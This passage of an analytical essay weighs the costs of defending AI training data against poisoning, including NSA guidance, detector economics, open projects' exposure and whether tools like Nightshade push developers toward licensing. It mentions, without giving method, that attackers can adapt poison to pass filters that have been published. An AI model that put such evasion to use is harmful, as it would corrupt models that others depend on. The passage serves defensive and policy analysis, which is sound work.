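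For web crawls, the NSA adopts Carlini and colleagues' proposal to trust material that appears on many sites. It advises organisations that can't afford to vet crawled data not to use it until a better system of trust exists. It also concedes that it is "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for filtering web-scale data.

The guidance is strongest on tampering after collection. Developers can use signatures and hashes to prove that nobody has altered a file since they saved it, but these checks don't detect changes the creator made before publication. Certificates can also miss poisoned data, because a supplier can honestly certify that it knows of no poison in a dataset that contains some.

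Some of the guidance's advice on detection now looks doubtful. It suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, but Souly and colleagues found in experiments published five months later that this hardly protects a model against a trigger. It also recommends anomaly detection, which did poorly in Furukawa and Oprea's test.

### Why the burden falls unevenly

A large laboratory can spread the cost of a detector over several expensive training runs. If the detector costs $1 million to create, that is 0.3% of the cost of a single $300 million run. The laboratory can also keep its filters secret and store crawls from before creators adopted a tool. Because it has the most to lose, the rule justifies more screening there than anywhere else.

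A small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't justify buying a $1 million detector to protect a $20,000 training run. It may not be able to borrow one either, since LightShed's code is available only for research. The firm also can't inspect the original model's training data. The NSA advises such firms to ask the model's developer for assurances about the data, but a small customer has little power to insist.

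The firm's own data is easier to vet. One person reading 5,000 examples at a minute each would need about 83 hours, at a cost of around $4,200 at $50 an hour. This adds a fifth to the cost of the run, but it may be worth paying if a faulty product could lose the firm a single large customer.

Open projects have a third problem, because they publish their sources and filters. Graf and colleagues point out that people can use this information to adapt poison until it passes the filters, although their own attempt to do so made no significant difference. An open project could publish its dataset and keep one filter private, but then outsiders couldn't fully reproduce its work.

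Money is also tight for open projects. O'Brien and colleagues, who released their models and filtering code, did all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, so a $1 million detector would have cost more than twice the value of that contract. When an open project vets a dataset, most of the benefit goes to other people who train on it, so a project that counted only its own losses would do too little vetting.

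Developers who publish their datasets get free help finding problems, as when outsiders found illegal images in LAION-5B. A laboratory that keeps its data private has to pay for all of the searching itself.

### Does poisoning make licences the cheaper choice?

At the rates above, filtering out poison costs a large developer little. Even 5 billion pictures would cost only about $2.8 million to clean at SemPurify's speed. Shan and colleagues point out that any filter has to process millions or billions of samples, and that burden is part of why poison is supposed to push developers towards licences. The low cost weakens that incentive.

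One way to test the argument is to add up what poison costs the developer of a language model. Suppose the developer spends $3 million on screening and still has a 1% chance of losing a $300 million training run, which adds $3 million in expected losses. Poison then costs it $6 million, or 60 cents per million tokens in a 10-trillion-token dataset. That comes to about 6 cents for a text as long as a novel, which is the most the developer would pay to license the text if avoiding poison were its only reason to do so.

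Kandpal and Raffel estimate that writing the same novel would cost about $150, assuming writers earn a very low wage. At that rate, the whole dataset would cost about $16 billion, more than 2,600 times the cost added by poison. Licensing existing work can cost much less than paying people to write it from scratch, but the gap is so large that screening costs alone can't plausibly close it.

A developer can also leave the work out, which costs less than either cleaning or licensing it. One illustrator's pictures are a tiny part of a dataset of 600 million, and most users would never notice they were missing. Exclusion suits an artist who wants to stay out of training but brings no income to one who hoped to sell a licence.

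Leaving work out becomes expensive only if many creators act together. Suppose poison made a developer discard 10% of its 10 trillion tokens. If that data is worth its share of the run's cost, the developer would pay up to $30 million to get it back, or about $2.80 per novel. The price could be much higher if the discarded data included most of the good writing on some subject, and lower if the developer could repeat other data instead, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

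The licensing argument is most convincing for a company that owns nearly all the pictures of a valuable character. A developer can't easily replace them with someone else's, and customers would notice if the model drew the character badly. Shan and colleagues say that several companies in creative industries have discussed using Nightshade on their copyrighted work. But if a tool like LightShed can restore the pictures, the most a developer would pay extra for a licence because of poison is the cost of cleaning them, plus an allowance for the risk that the cleaning fails. Martin and colleagues found that the current tools leave regular patterns that a detector can learn, so for now the cost of cleaning is low. Such a company probably gets more bargaining power from its ability to sue than from poison.
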